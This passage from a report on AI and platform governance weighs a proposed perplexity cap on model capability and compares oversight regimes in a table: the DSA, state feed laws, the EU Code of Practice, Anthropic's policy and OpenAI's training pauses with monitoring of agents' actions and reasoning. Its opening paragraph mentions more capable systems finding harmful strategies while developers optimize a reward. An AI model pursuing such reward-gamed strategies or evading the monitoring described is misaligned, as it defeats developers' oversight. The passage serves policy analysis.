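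The last objection is the most serious for systems that optimize proxies, because developers do most of the reward optimization in that later training. A limit on perplexity would restrict how capable a model is when this training begins, but not how far developers then optimize the reward. The starting capability matters if more capable systems find harmful strategies that weaker ones miss. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but thinks it is much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

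So far the limit is only a proposal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Whether it could hold a common cap would depend largely on whether a company was sure to lose something by crossing it. Under a purely voluntary limit, a developer that goes slightly past the cap faces only a small extra chance of a disaster it would share with everyone, as did the players who kept their expensive chips.

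### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it limits | What people monitor | How fast a finding changes behaviour | Who must prove safety | Shape it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | No fixed level; the Commission can require design changes | Systemic risks, through yearly assessments and audits that each platform arranges | 105 days for TikTok Lite; almost three years, without a decision, for TikTok's feed | The platform must assess and reduce risks; the Commission must prove a breach | Smooth and reversible |
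| New York and California feed laws | Personalized feeds for minors without a parent's consent | Age and consent, but not well-being | At once when in force, after long delays for rule-making and lawsuits | The state, wherever a court treats the feed as speech | Harm at any level, or a threshold that could be very low |
| EU Code of Practice | Development, sale and use of models above the accepted tier of risk, less a safety margin | Capabilities, safeguards and serious incidents | First incident reports in 2 to 15 days; no equally short deadline for stopping | The developer, in reports to the AI Office | A threshold that tests can roughly locate |
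| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Little in advance; a pause depends on having a significant lead | Dated safety goals and risk reports | On dates that Anthropic sets and can revise | Anthropic, mostly to itself | Smooth, and slow enough for plans to keep up |
| OpenAI's pauses and proposed safety cases | Training runs with a failed safety case or an unanswered alert | Agents' actions, reasoning and internal activity | About an hour for an alert; pauses of 11 days and two weeks | The training team, before senior colleagues with a veto | A threshold whose crossing shows quickly and is reversible |
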